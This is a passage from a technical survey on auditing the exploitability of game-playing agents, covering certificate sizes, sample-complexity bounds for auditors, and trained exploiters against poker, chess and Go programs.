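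Each round also gives a lower bound on exploitability. The opponent can play y in the real game, with any moves at all outside the trunk, and the agent then earns at most β(x, y). So

v − β(x, y) ≤ exploitability of x ≤ v − α*(x)

In the earlier five-node example, v = 0 and the agent makes the risky move half the time. The lower bound is −0.6, which is uninformative, and the upper bound is 0.4. Exploring below the risky move brings the bounds closer together. They become equal once x and y no longer reach any unexplored leaf, and y is then an exact best response in the full game.

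If the lower bound rises above ε, the audit can stop, because no trunk of any size can certify the agent at that tolerance. Any other opponent that holds the agent below v − ε proves the same thing. An auditor can therefore reject a badly flawed agent without building a large trunk, so it makes sense to look for an exploiter first.

### Where the game value comes from

The number α*(x) is meaningful without v, since it is a payoff the agent is sure to average against anyone. But the auditor needs an upper bound on v to turn it into a bound on exploitability. Overestimating v only loosens the result, but underestimating it can make the guarantee false. For example, the first player in 3×3 Dark Hex can always win, so v = 1. If an auditor assumed v = 0, an agent that averages 0 from the first seat would look perfect, although its exploitability is 1.

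Li and Huang calculate v with an iterative solver. If their figure is within η of the true value, they add η to the bound to account for the error. They also tested the bound against an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever the agent changed strategy. The agent's expected loss in its worst hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly equal to the certificate's bound.

The auditor does not need to know v if the agent plays both seats, because v cancels out when the two results are averaged. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) scores programs this way, and the averaging also works for one-sided certificates. If the agent is sure to earn at least α₁ from one seat and α₂ from the other, its average exploitability is at most −(α₁ + α₂)/2. Neither seat's exploitability can be negative, so an average of at most 0.05 means that neither is above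 0.1. However, the auditor needs a trunk for each seat, and one may have to be far larger than the other.

If there is no symmetry to use, any opponent strategy y gives the upper bound v ≤ β*(y). The auditor can choose y freely, so a sparse strategy is enough if a good one exists.

### Repeated pennies still needs an enormous trunk

In repeated matching pennies, the opponent sees the agent's earlier moves, but the agent learns nothing. Every ordinary certificate for this game is very large, and so is every one-sided certificate, which drops the opponent's half of the guarantee. The bit-counting argument still applies because it uses only α*(x) ≥ 1/2 − ε, which a one-sided certificate must show. The trunk must therefore have at least N^(1−3ε) leaves for any agent in that seat, however it was trained. For 20 rounds and ε = 0.05, that is 17 billion leaves.

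If the agent itself tosses fair coins, the same reasoning gives a sharper bound, which does not appear in Zhang and Sandholm's paper:

1. Let the opponent toss fair coins too. The complete record of a game then has 2T bits, where T is the number of rounds.
2. Suppose play leaves the trunk with r rounds still undecided, on average. The agent's pessimistic payoff is 1/2 − r/2T. This must be at least 1/2 − ε, so r is at most 2εT.
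3. Each undecided round hides at most two bits. The leaf where play left the trunk therefore accounts for at least 2T − 4εT bits, and a trunk with M leaves can account for at most log₂ M.

Hence

M ≥ 2^(2T(1−2ε)) = N^(1−2ε)

For T = 20 and ε = 0.05, the trunk needs at least 2³⁶ leaves, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ of the 1.1 × 10¹² in the full tree. This lower bound can't be raised, because a trunk of exactly that size works. If exploration stops two rounds before the end, the agent is guaranteed to win half of the first 18 rounds on average, which gives 0.45. An ordinary certificate built the same way can leave out only one round at this tolerance, so the one-sided version is four times smaller. It is still impractically large, even though a few lines of proof from the program's code are enough to show that it plays perfectly.

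### Agents that always play the same move

An agent that always plays the same move in a given position is much easier to check. In a uniform, alternating tree without chance, at most √N of the N possible games can occur when it plays. This is about half the number in an ordinary certificate for a game with perfect information. With 35 moves per position and a depth of eight moves, √N is about 1.5 million games.

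This count doesn't depend on how well the agent plays or on what the players can see. Since the trunk contains everything that could happen against this agent, it gives the exact exploitability. In 20-round pennies, about a million games would be enough to check an agent that plays a memorised sequence of coins, and the check would show that an opponent who knows the sequence wins every round. This is typical of games with hidden information, where good play often has to be random and the strategies that are easiest to check tend to be bad.

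Fixing the agent's strategy reduces the number of possible games from N to √N if the agent makes half the moves. Suppose instead that the opponent enters a string of 40 bits and the agent then chooses whether to win or lose. A sensible agent would always choose to win, but a flaw could make an agent choose to lose after one particular string. A trunk that omits even one of the 1.1 trillion possible strings can't rule out such a flaw.

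Zhang and Sandholm use a similar game to prove that finding a certificate can take exponential time. The player who enters the bits wins if they match a secret string, and otherwise the other player decides who wins. An algorithm that has to find good play may need to try almost every string. If the agent being audited enters the bits and always enters the same string, the auditor needs only one game, because the agent either wins or gives the opponent the chance to beat it. An auditor with a fixed agent therefore doesn't have to search for good play, but still has to search for a flaw.

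### Agents that give every move some probability

The theorems on sparse equilibria don't help an auditor whose agent plays a different strategy. The small trunks in the 2020 experiments likewise belong to strategies that a linear program selected, and the same trunks might not certify anything about a neural network trained on the same games.

Leduc poker with unlimited raises is an extreme case. The game has small exact certificates, but suppose an agent responds to every raise by raising again with at least a small probability. An opponent who keeps raising will sometimes take this agent out of any finite trunk, to a leaf below which the agent's losses have no limit. Then α*(x) = −∞, so the agent has no finite one-sided certificate, even if its exploitability is close to zero.

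If payoffs are bounded, a small probability of leaving the trunk does much less harm. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1 and no opponent can make play leave the trunk with probability above δ. Then α*(x) is at most δ below what the agent would earn against a best-responding opponent. In an ordinary certificate, low probabilities help with only one side of the gap, but a one-sided certificate uses only that side.

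For example, let the agent have a favourite move in every position and play it 99% of the time. There are again 35 moves per position, and each player moves four times. Two possible trunks are:

| What the trunk includes | Finished games explored | Most that α*(x) can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Games with only favourite moves by the agent | 1.5 million | 0.039 |
| Games with at most one other move by the agent | 206 million | 0.0006 |

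The larger trunk still contains only 0.009% of all possible games. But if the agent plays its most likely move 90% of the time, the same trunk can lose up to 0.05, and at 60% it can lose more than half the payoff range. Long games have a similar effect, because an agent that makes 40 moves per game and plays its most likely move 99% of the time will depart from it at least twice in 6% of games.

A developer who is willing to change the agent can remove the rare moves. The certificate then applies to the new agent, which may be just as good and takes less computation to check.

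Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, study this way of leaving things out in Markov decision processes, which are models with chance and a single decision-maker who sees the current state. A game against a fixed agent has this form if the opponent sees everything. They call a set of states a core if no strategy can leave it with a probability of δ or more. Their algorithm finds one as follows:

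1. Give every state an upper bound on the probability of escaping from there to unexplored states. At first all these bounds are 1.
2. Sample a path, favouring steps that are likely and lead to states with high bounds, and add its states to the core.
3. Work back along the path. At each state, replace the bound with the weighted average of the bounds that follow, for whichever action makes this average highest.
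4. Stop when the bound at the starting state is below δ.

Finding the smallest core is NP-complete, but on some models this algorithm found a small one in orders of magnitude less time than listing all the states would take. The algorithm needs exact probabilities, so an auditor would need access to the agent's action probabilities. The result still holds in games where the opponent can't see everything, because seeing more can only help the opponent escape the core.

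A core ignores payoffs, so it can be larger than the audit requires. In the three-node example, the opponent can enter the million-position subtree at will, so a core has to include it, even though payoff bounds alone show that entering is a mistake. Křetínský and Meggendorfer originally claimed that cores were almost always necessary, but corrected this after they and their reviewers found a counterexample of the same kind. They report that such cases were rare in their experiments.

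### How much the opponent learns

An auditor can sometimes use random sampling to replace an agent that uses every action with one that is easier to check. The sampling lemma applies to any strategy x, so the auditor can draw pure strategies at random from x and certify their mixture x̂. With high probability, a trunk that certifies x̂ at tolerance ε also certifies x at ε plus the sampling error. The number of draws needed depends on D, which here measures how much the opponent, but not the agent, learns during a game.

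If we swap the seats in repeated pennies, so that the agent sees the opponent's earlier moves and the opponent sees nothing, then D = 1. For 20 rounds, a sampling error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, about 6,600 pure strategies are enough. The opponent has about a million possible sequences, so the auditor has to examine at most 6.9 billion games, or 0.6% of the tree. This works for any agent in the informed seat, even one that tosses fair coins. A direct certificate for the coin-tossing agent in this seat would still need 69 billion leaves, because step 1 of the bit-counting argument doesn't depend on which player sees the other's moves.

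In the uninformed seat, D is about a million, and the lemma requires more samples than the game has leaves.

An informed agent might also play a sparse strategy from the start. For ε = 0.05, a mixture of about 2,800 pure strategies is enough, and the trunk then covers at most 2.9 billion games, with no sampling error. Any agent in the uninformed seat would need a trunk with 17 billion leaves. At 100 rounds, the sampling method requires about 4 × 10³⁴ games from the informed seat, while every trunk for the uninformed seat has at least 10⁵¹ leaves. The audit is smaller for the informed seat, but at this length it is far too large to be practical for either one.

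To sample a pure strategy, the auditor must know what the agent would do at every information set the opponent could bring about, including ones that never come up in normal play. An auditor who can feed positions to the network can find this out during the best-response calculation, by drawing one action from the network's probabilities at each new information set and keeping it fixed for that sampled strategy. An auditor limited to playthroughs sees only the actions along one path per game. That is enough if the agent makes a single choice, as in a normal-form game, but not if its later moves depend on what the opponent does.

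In poker, D is enormous whichever seat the agent takes, so neither seat offers much relief.

### Finding the smallest trunk for a given agent

Zhang and Sandholm left open in 2020 whether finding a small certificate is easy when the agent's strategy is already fixed. Their set-cover game implies that in general it isn't, although they used it only for the case where an algorithm also chooses the strategies. If the agent picks one of the m sets uniformly at random and never resigns, and the opponent always leaves, the agent gets 1/(2m). If the explored sets cover every element, staying would give the agent at least 1/m, so the certificate is exact. If they miss an element, the opponent can stay and name it, so α*(x) = 0.

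The smallest trunk for this fixed pair is therefore the one that explores a smallest set cover. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain logarithmic factor of its size, even with the whole tree as input. The same argument applies to a one-sided certificate. As in the original proof, ε must be below 1/(2m), so the argument doesn't show that the problem is hard at a fixed tolerance.

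The problem is hard in this game because the opponent can't see which set the agent picked. Researchers who verify probabilistic systems have studied the case where the opponent sees everything. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) defines a witnessing subsystem as a part of a Markov decision process that is enough to show that the probability of reaching a goal is at least λ. Transitions to states outside the subsystem count as failures. If the goal is a win for the agent, failure is a loss, and λ = v − ε, then a witnessing subsystem whose bound holds for every opponent strategy is a one-sided certificate for a win-or-lose game.

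Funke and colleagues show that the smallest witness is easy to find when the model is a tree with only chance moves. Their algorithm works up from the leaves. For each node and each number k, it stores the highest probability of reaching the goal that a subsystem of k states below that node can guarantee. The method extends to opponents who see everything. At each of the opponent's nodes, the algorithm would divide the k states among the branches to make the worst branch as good as possible. Finding the smallest trunk for a fixed agent against such an opponent therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the whole tree.

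Even without loops or an opponent, the problem becomes NP-complete if different paths can lead to the same state, as they can in chess. Whether a shared state is worth including depends on which of the paths to it are also in the subsystem, so the algorithm can no longer treat branches separately. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier, 2021) proves that the problem remains hard when the model is nearly a simple chain, with at most six states in each link.

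Exact methods are slow in practice too. In Funke and colleagues' tests on two families of Markov chains, they exceeded a 30-minute limit almost every time. A heuristic based on linear programming often found small witnesses, including on a model with 15,875 states. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several requirements at once.

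A certificate in this line of work assigns each state a number that is supposed to be a lower bound on the agent's chance of winning from there. The auditor checks each state separately, confirming that its number is no higher than the weighted average of the numbers of the states that can follow, whichever action the opponent chooses. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. States with the number zero pass automatically, so the auditor can leave them unexplored.

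Finding these numbers is harder than checking them. Funke and colleagues' heuristic needs the complete model as input, and an auditor who has the complete model can calculate the agent's exploitability directly. The core-finding algorithm needs only a way to generate the next states and their probabilities, so it is the better starting point for a game too large to list in full.

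## How many games must an auditor play?

The size of a trunk measures how much evidence a guarantee needs. An auditor who doesn't know which positions matter also has to search through the others, so collecting that evidence can take far more games than the trunk has nodes.

### A short certificate that takes exponential time to find

Zhang and Sandholm proved this with their secret-string game, in which the first player wins by entering the right n bits and otherwise lets the second player decide the result. The certificate contains only the winning line of play and one unexplored leaf beside each move, so for n = 20 it has 41 nodes.

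An algorithm can find that line only by trial and error, since each failure rules out one string and gives no information about the others. If the string is random and n = 20, the search takes about 524,000 tries on average. The gap stays at its maximum until the line is found, because the second player can win after every explored string, while any unexplored string could be a win for the first. An algorithm that stops after trying 99% of the strings without success therefore provides no partial guarantee.

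This game has perfect information and no chance moves, and certificates tend to be small in such games. The proof also lets the algorithm expand any position, so the difficulty doesn't come from being limited to playthroughs. Zhang and Sandholm attribute it to the lack of a heuristic for where to look. Chess programs do have one, since the first move they try is usually good enough.

The number of expansions needed grows at most roughly exponentially with the certificate's size. A certificate with d nodes is at most d moves deep, so an algorithm that always expands the shallowest unexplored leaf will find it after on the order of b^d expansions, where b is the largest number of moves available in any position.

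### One secret sequence

In the audit version, the opponent makes the n binary moves, and a flawed agent then makes a winning move after every sequence except a secret one. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, this agent's exploitability is 1, the maximum, because an opponent who knows the sequence wins every game.

A single game along that sequence proves that the flaw exists, but ruling it out takes on the order of 2^n games. In every other game the agent behaves exactly like a sound one, so an auditor can't learn from earlier results which sequence to try next. If the secret sequence is random, an auditor who tries m different sequences finds it with probability m/2^n.

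With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 sequences. The table gives the chance that an auditor misses the flaw:

| Games played | Opponent moves at random | Opponent never repeats a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 38.5% | 4.6% |
| 1,048,576 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.7% | 0 |

With 40 moves instead of 20, trying each sequence once at a thousand games a second would take 35 years.

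This is an artificial flaw, because the agent's play gives no sign that the opponent is getting closer to the secret sequence. Suppose instead that the agent loses 1/20 of a point for each correct move the opponent makes before the first wrong one. The auditor can then tell from the score which move to change, and 21 games are enough to find the whole sequence. Real agents also have weaknesses that ordinary opponents almost never encounter, but training has uncovered some of them, so those weaknesses can't have been as isolated as the secret sequence.

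### When the results are noisy

If the game involves chance, or the agent randomises, one game per sequence is no longer enough. Suppose the opponent has K complete plans for playing the game, and the auditor can learn nothing about one plan from the results of the others. The auditor wants to estimate, to within ε, how much the best plan earns.

Estimating the best plan's average payoff is in general no easier than finding the plan, even though the auditor needs only a number. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees a noisy payoff. In the worst case, any method that estimates the best average payoff to within ε, with probability at least 2/3, needs on the order of K/ε² tries, where K is the number of options, and finding a near-best option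 takes about as many.

The proof compares two situations, both with payoffs that have a standard deviation of 1:

1. In the first situation, plan 1 earns ε on average and every other plan earns 0. A correct estimate is between 0 and 2ε.
2. The second situation is the same except that one of the other plans earns 4ε. A correct estimate is now between 3ε and 5ε, so no estimate is correct in both situations.
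3. Let the improved plan be the one that the method tries least often in the first situation. Out of m games, it gets at most m/(K − 1) on average.
4. Telling an average of 0 from an average of 4ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tries. With fewer, the results look much the same in both situations, and the method will often give the wrong answer in one of them.

Working through the constants gives

m ≥ (K − 1) / (36ε²)

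For the roughly one million sequences of 20 binary moves and ε = 0.05, that is more than 11 million games. The same argument applies to an auditor who only wants to know whether any plan earns more than some threshold. Sampling error limits what an auditor can establish about even a single gamble, and here the auditor must overcome it for every plan.

If the results of different plans are related, the auditor may need far fewer games. Suppose each of the 20 moves adds a fixed amount to the opponent's average winnings, whatever the other moves are. Then the average result of every sequence can be calculated from 21 numbers, which are the average result of a baseline sequence and the effect of changing each move. The auditor can estimate these numbers by playing 21 sequences several times each to reduce noise, and then work out the best sequence without having played it.

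Lee and colleagues study a more general version in which the learner sees a random situation before choosing, much as a poker player sees her cards. The expected payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the situation and the choice, and the weights are unknown. Learning a good strategy takes on the order of d/ε² samples. Estimating the best strategy's expected payoff can take a number of samples that grows only as √d, which is 100 when there are 10,000 features. In this case, an auditor could estimate how well the best opponent does with fewer samples than it takes to learn how that opponent plays.

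Their most general method is impractical because its sample count also contains the factor 2^(C/ε)/ε⁵, where C depends on the number of choices. A second method is more promising for audits. It needs on the order of √d/ε² samples to estimate an upper bound on the best payoff, and a guarantee requires such a bound on what any opponent can win. The bound is tight if the features follow a Gaussian distribution but may be loose otherwise.

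Both methods need features that vary enough in every direction, and certain averages of those features must be known or estimated separately. Without enough variation, the number of samples needed can return to d/ε². For instance, giving every plan its own feature makes any problem linear, but the linear form then contains no useful information. Lee and colleagues also give an example with only two choices, where the payoffs are either pure noise or completely determined by the features. With fewer than about d/16 samples, no method can reliably distinguish the two cases.

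An auditor therefore needs a good reason to believe that the payoffs are linear. They are not linear for the agent with the secret sequence, so an auditor who assumed they were would fit 21 numbers to an unbroken run of wins and wrongly conclude that the agent was perfect.

### Checking is cheap when each player moves once

Hart and Nisan (2013) point out in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that an auditor can check a set of strategies in a normal-form game with many players without looking at most of the outcomes. For a given player, the auditor samples the other players' choices from their strategies and measures the average payoff of each of that player's options. Each query looks up the payoffs for one combination of choices, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the numbers of players and options.

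For example, a game where each of 40 players has two options has 1.1 trillion possible outcomes. The auditor needs only 80 averages, one for each option of each player. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, about 130,000 queries are enough to measure, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much each player could gain by deviating.

An exact check takes far more work. In Hart and Nisan's example, the players are paired off for matching pennies and everyone tosses a fair coin. Changing one player's payoff in a single outcome would break the equilibrium, so an exact check has to look at essentially every outcome.

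This altered outcome is as well hidden as the secret sequence, but it does almost no harm. No player can cause it alone, because 39 other coins must also land the right way. It changes what a deviating player earns by less than one part in 500 billion, which an approximate check can ignore. In the audit game, by contrast, the opponent makes all the moves and can follow the secret sequence every time.

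Finding an equilibrium can be much harder than checking one. Babichenko (2018), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proves that the number of queries needed to find an approximate equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even when each player has only two options and the algorithm is randomised. The result applies to approximate equilibria in which players use only options close to optimal. The lower bound grows very slowly, roughly as 2^(n/22,170) for n players, so it is of little use for games of practical size.

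*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) shows that when two players have N options each, finding an approximate equilibrium can take N^(2−o(1)) queries, nearly the whole table of N² outcomes. Checking a given pair of strategies, however, takes on the order of N log N/ε² queries.

These results are for games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In zero-sum games, finding an approximate equilibrium takes few queries, as checking one does. Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, credit Goldberg and Roth with a randomised algorithm that needs on the order of k log k/ε² queries when each player has k options. So the large gap between finding and checking doesn't apply to the zero-sum games considered here.

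The algorithm has to be randomised. Fearnley and Savani prove that a deterministic one needs on the order of k² queries for any fixed tolerance below half the payoff range. If it makes far fewer, at least half of the columns in the payoff table have few known entries, and one of these columns could be an option that always wins. A randomised algorithm would probably detect such a column by checking a few random entries. But even randomised algorithms need on the order of k² queries to get within 1/(6k) of equilibrium, and *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) shows that an exact equilibrium can require all k².

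If the agent is fixed, an auditor only has to test the opponent's k options. With k = 100,000, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, about 3,040 games per option are enough. That is 304 million games, or 3% of the 10 billion outcomes in the table.

### Why many moves remove the advantage

Any sequential game can be rewritten as a normal-form game in which each player chooses a complete plan before play begins, but the number of plans multiplies with every decision point. In three rounds of repeated matching pennies, the opponent's plan must specify a first move, a second move for each of the agent's two possible first moves, and a third move for each of four possible histories. With two options at each of these seven points, there are 2⁷ = 128 plans, although the tree has only 64 leaves. For 20 rounds, the number of plans has 315,653 digits.

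Many plans share the same early moves, so a single game provides evidence about all the plans that would have led to it. An auditor therefore doesn't need to test every plan separately, which would be infeasible anyway. The number of games needed to learn a sequential game depends on the number of information sets and actions, not on the number of complete plans.

The worst-case bound from Bai and colleagues, on the order of (XA + YB)/ε² playthroughs, has this form: X and A count the agent's information sets and the actions at each, and Y and B the opponent's. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, strengthened it to include the probability of failure δ:

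number of games ≥ c · (XA + YB) · ln(1/(4δ)) / ε²

where c is a constant. They also show that if the number of actions varies between information sets, the bound can be larger by a factor equal to the length of the game. In that version the players receive a payoff at every step, so the total can be as large as the number of steps.

Fixing the agent's strategy doesn't avoid this difficulty. In the games Fiegel and colleagues use for their proof, one player's moves have no effect, so only the other player has anything to learn. That player makes a series of moves and then receives a noisy payoff that depends on all of them, which is essentially a noisy version of the secret-sequence game. An auditor with a fixed agent might avoid the XA term, but the YB/ε² term remains in the worst case.

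These theorems are about finding a good strategy, but an auditor may only want to know how much the best strategy wins. Lee and colleagues' argument also applies to that question, because the sequences in such a game are unrelated options.

Under this formula, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the bound by 3.4, and halving ε multiplies it by 4. Adding one binary move to the opponent's sequence doubles the bound, so ten extra moves increase it about as much as making the audit 32 times more precise.

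Better algorithms can't greatly reduce the number of games needed in the worst case, because existing ones already come close to the lower bound. One algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues matches it up to logarithmic factors if it is given the structure of the players' information sets in advance. Another doesn't need this information, but it requires more games by a factor equal to the length of the game.

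The algorithm that knows the structure, like those of Bai and colleagues, explores each action roughly in proportion to how much of the game follows it. An auditor can choose test opponents the same way. Suppose the opponent has up to 20 moves and can either stop or continue at each one. The game can end in only 21 ways, but an opponent who tosses a coin at every move would reach the last ending only once in about a million games. If the opponent instead stops at the first move with probability 1/21, at the second with probability 1/20, and so on, each ending comes up once in 21 games on average. This makes a flaw at the far end of the game easy to find, but only if the auditor knows the shape of the tree.

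All of these bounds are for an auditor who still has to find out where to look. Once the auditor has fixed a trunk, the remaining cost is to estimate its chance probabilities, and Zhang and Sandholm give a number of samples that is enough. Let N be the number of nodes in the trunk, and let R be the largest number of leaves that chance can lead to once both players' moves are fixed. To estimate all payoffs to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample each chance node

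p · (R² / 2ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

times, where p is the probability that chance allows play to reach that node. In an audit, the agent's own random moves count as chance. With R = 10, N = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, a node with p = 0.01 needs about 2,100 samples, no matter how large the rest of the game is.

### What a clean record shows

An auditor can't rule out a hidden flaw from a run of games without a loss, but can put an upper bound on how often the agent loses to the kind of opponents it faced. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of no losses in m independent games is (1 − p)^m. For large m, this falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/m, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after a million games without a loss, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the agent loses fewer than 3 games in a million against opponents drawn in the same way.

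Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when they find no cases of a side effect in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

Thoroughness matters just as much in an audit. Against an opponent who moves at random, the agent with the 20-move secret sequence loses 0.95 games in a million on average. An auditor who saw no losses in a million games would correctly state that the agent loses fewer than 3 games in a million against this opponent, even though its exploitability is 1.

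*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups in drug trials. An auditor can treat each test opponent as a subgroup. If the agent plays 10,000 games against each of 100 opponents and never loses, the limit on its loss rate against any one of them is 3 in 10,000. The limit must rise to 7.6 in 10,000 to hold for all 100 at once with 95% confidence.

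Even a perfect poker player loses many hands, so the auditor can't rely on a record without losses. The auditor has to estimate average winnings instead, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² games against each opponent.

A clean record against random play is also some evidence of how the agent would do against opponents who are only moderately selective. In *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023) call a strategy σ-smooth if it gives none of the K options a probability above 1/(σK). They show that if players can deviate only to smooth strategies, the number of queries needed to find an approximate equilibrium of a normal-form game doesn't depend on K.

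The same restriction helps the auditor. A σ-smooth opponent plays each sequence at most 1/σ times as often as an opponent who chooses uniformly, so the agent loses to it at most 1/σ times as often. After m clean games against uniformly random play, the limit on the agent's loss rate against a σ-smooth opponent is 3/(σm). With a million games and σ = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.03% of its games, even against an opponent who concentrates on the worst 1% of sequences.

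An opponent who always plays the secret sequence is σ-smooth only for σ = 1/K. The limit on the loss rate is then 3K/m, or about 3.1 after a million games, which is uninformative because a loss rate can't exceed 1.

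## What do trained exploiters reveal, and what do they leave open?

Random test games are unlikely to reach a rare flaw, so researchers usually train an opponent to look for one. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues introduced this as a general measure called approximate exploitability. The auditor freezes the agent, trains an exploiter against it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and reports how much the exploiter wins as a lower bound on exploitability.

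Local best response already did something similar for poker, but it relied on hand-written poker knowledge. Timbers and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a neural network and a search, so their method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Before each move, the exploiter repeats two steps several hundred times:

1. Draw the agent's hidden cards at random, with the exact probabilities implied by how the agent has played so far.
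2. Simulate a continuation of the game from there, favouring moves that the network and the earlier simulations rate highly.

The exploiter then picks a move according to how often the simulations tried each one, and the network learns from the finished games. Step 1 does not use the agent's real cards, although that would be simpler, because it would give the exploiter information that no legal opponent has, and its winnings would no longer be a valid lower bound.

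Step 1 requires the agent's action probabilities and a list of possible hidden hands short enough to check in full. An auditor who can only play against the agent can still train an exploiter that doesn't use search and learns only from the games it plays.

### How much do trained exploiters miss?

In small games, the auditor can compare the exploiter's winnings with those of an exact best response. Timbers and colleagues did this for Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. They tested agents that chose actions at random and agents trained with A2C, a standard learning method. The winnings below are totals across both seats.

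| Game and agent | How the exploiter stored what it learned | Exploiter's winnings | Best response | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, random | Table | 4.72 | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc, random | Neural network | 4.07 | 4.74 | 85.9% |
| Leduc, A2C | Neural network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93.3% |
| Liar's Dice, random | Table | 1.52 | 1.56 | 97.4% |
| Liar's Dice, random | Neural network | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94.2% |
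| Liar's Dice, A2C | Neural network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 96.8% |

These are good estimates, but the games are tiny. This version of Leduc has only 936 information sets, and the neural-network exploiter still missed 14% of what it could have won from a random player. In large games, an exploiter needs a neural network because a table with an entry for every information set would not fit in memory.

Timbers and colleagues also tested a version of no-limit hold'em with four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, bet everything). This game has about 4 × 10¹³ information sets, but they could work out the exploitability of three very simple agents by hand. The figures are in big blinds per game, again summed over both seats.

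| Agent | Trained exploiter | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) | 2.33 |
| Acts at random | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) | 8.80 |

Local best response assumes that the opponent will call for the rest of the game, so it is ideally suited to exploiting the agent that always calls. It does badly against the random agent because it looks only one action ahead. The trained exploiter has the opposite pattern. An auditor who runs both methods and keeps the larger result would find almost all of the exploitability in all three cases. That result is still only a lower bound, because both methods give lower bounds.

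It is hard to know how far this applies to strong agents, because all three agents here have obvious weaknesses and nobody has an exact value to compare with in a full-sized game.

Training an exploiter also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the 30 microseconds needed to calculate an exact best response. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day. They see no strong reason to use the method where the exact calculation is feasible.

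### An uninformative failure in chess

Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In chess, the exploiter beat the agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not those trained for 100,000 or more.

The later agents were not especially strong. Even with search, the agent couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5, so better opponents were presumably already available. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won at the start of training and so had no rewards to learn from. An exploiter would have the same difficulty finding a secret sequence of moves that beats the agent.

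### Exploiters in Go

The exploiter did much better in Go. The agent's network, even without search, won every game against two older Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploiter still learned to beat the agent reliably however much search the agent used, although more search made the exploit take longer to find.

The exploiter did not pass until the board was almost full. Then both sides passed, which ends the game, and the exploiter won on the final count. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones (those that cannot escape capture) before counting, and the agent would have won. Most Go software doesn't remove them.

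The agent misjudged these final positions because it had probably seen such boards only early in its training. Its network rated passing as a certain win. In one game, further search lowered that rating to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent still passed because its search had already tried that move so many times.

Whether this is a real weakness depends on the rules the agent will play under once deployed. The payoffs in the game tree define exploitability, so an auditor should check that the simulator scores games the same way as the real setting.

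This explanation doesn't apply to the best-known case, the exploiter that Wang and colleagues trained in 2022 against the superhuman Go program KataGo. The exploiter won by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

In 2024 several of the same researchers tested three defences. One trained the program on hand-built positions that resembled the attack. Another alternated over many rounds between training an exploiter and training the program to resist it. The last used a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known exploits, but newly trained exploiters beat all three.

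An audit that reuses old exploiters can therefore give a false sense of progress. The auditor has to train new exploiters after every change to the agent.

### Exact answers for larger games

Rudolph and colleagues have made it possible to compute an agent's exact exploitability in games far larger than Leduc. Most earlier papers that reported exact exploitability used Leduc or a similarly small game, and the largest game Rudolph and colleagues found in their survey had 24,576 information sets. Their own five games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets each.

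| Game | States | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

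In the last four games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell has to choose again or, in the abrupt versions, loses the turn.

The calculation is feasible because it works with each player's information sets and actions instead of the full tree, which makes the representation about 1,000 times more compact. It also regenerates parts of the payoff table as needed instead of storing the whole table.

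Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on each game. They tried 50 settings per algorithm with three runs each, then repeated the five best settings with ten new runs each. The full comparison took 7,000 runs of ten million steps each and more than 345,000 processor hours.

Three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to good results, produced the least exploitable agents. None of the four more specialised algorithms outperformed them. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are fairly similar, and that other settings or longer training could change the ranking.

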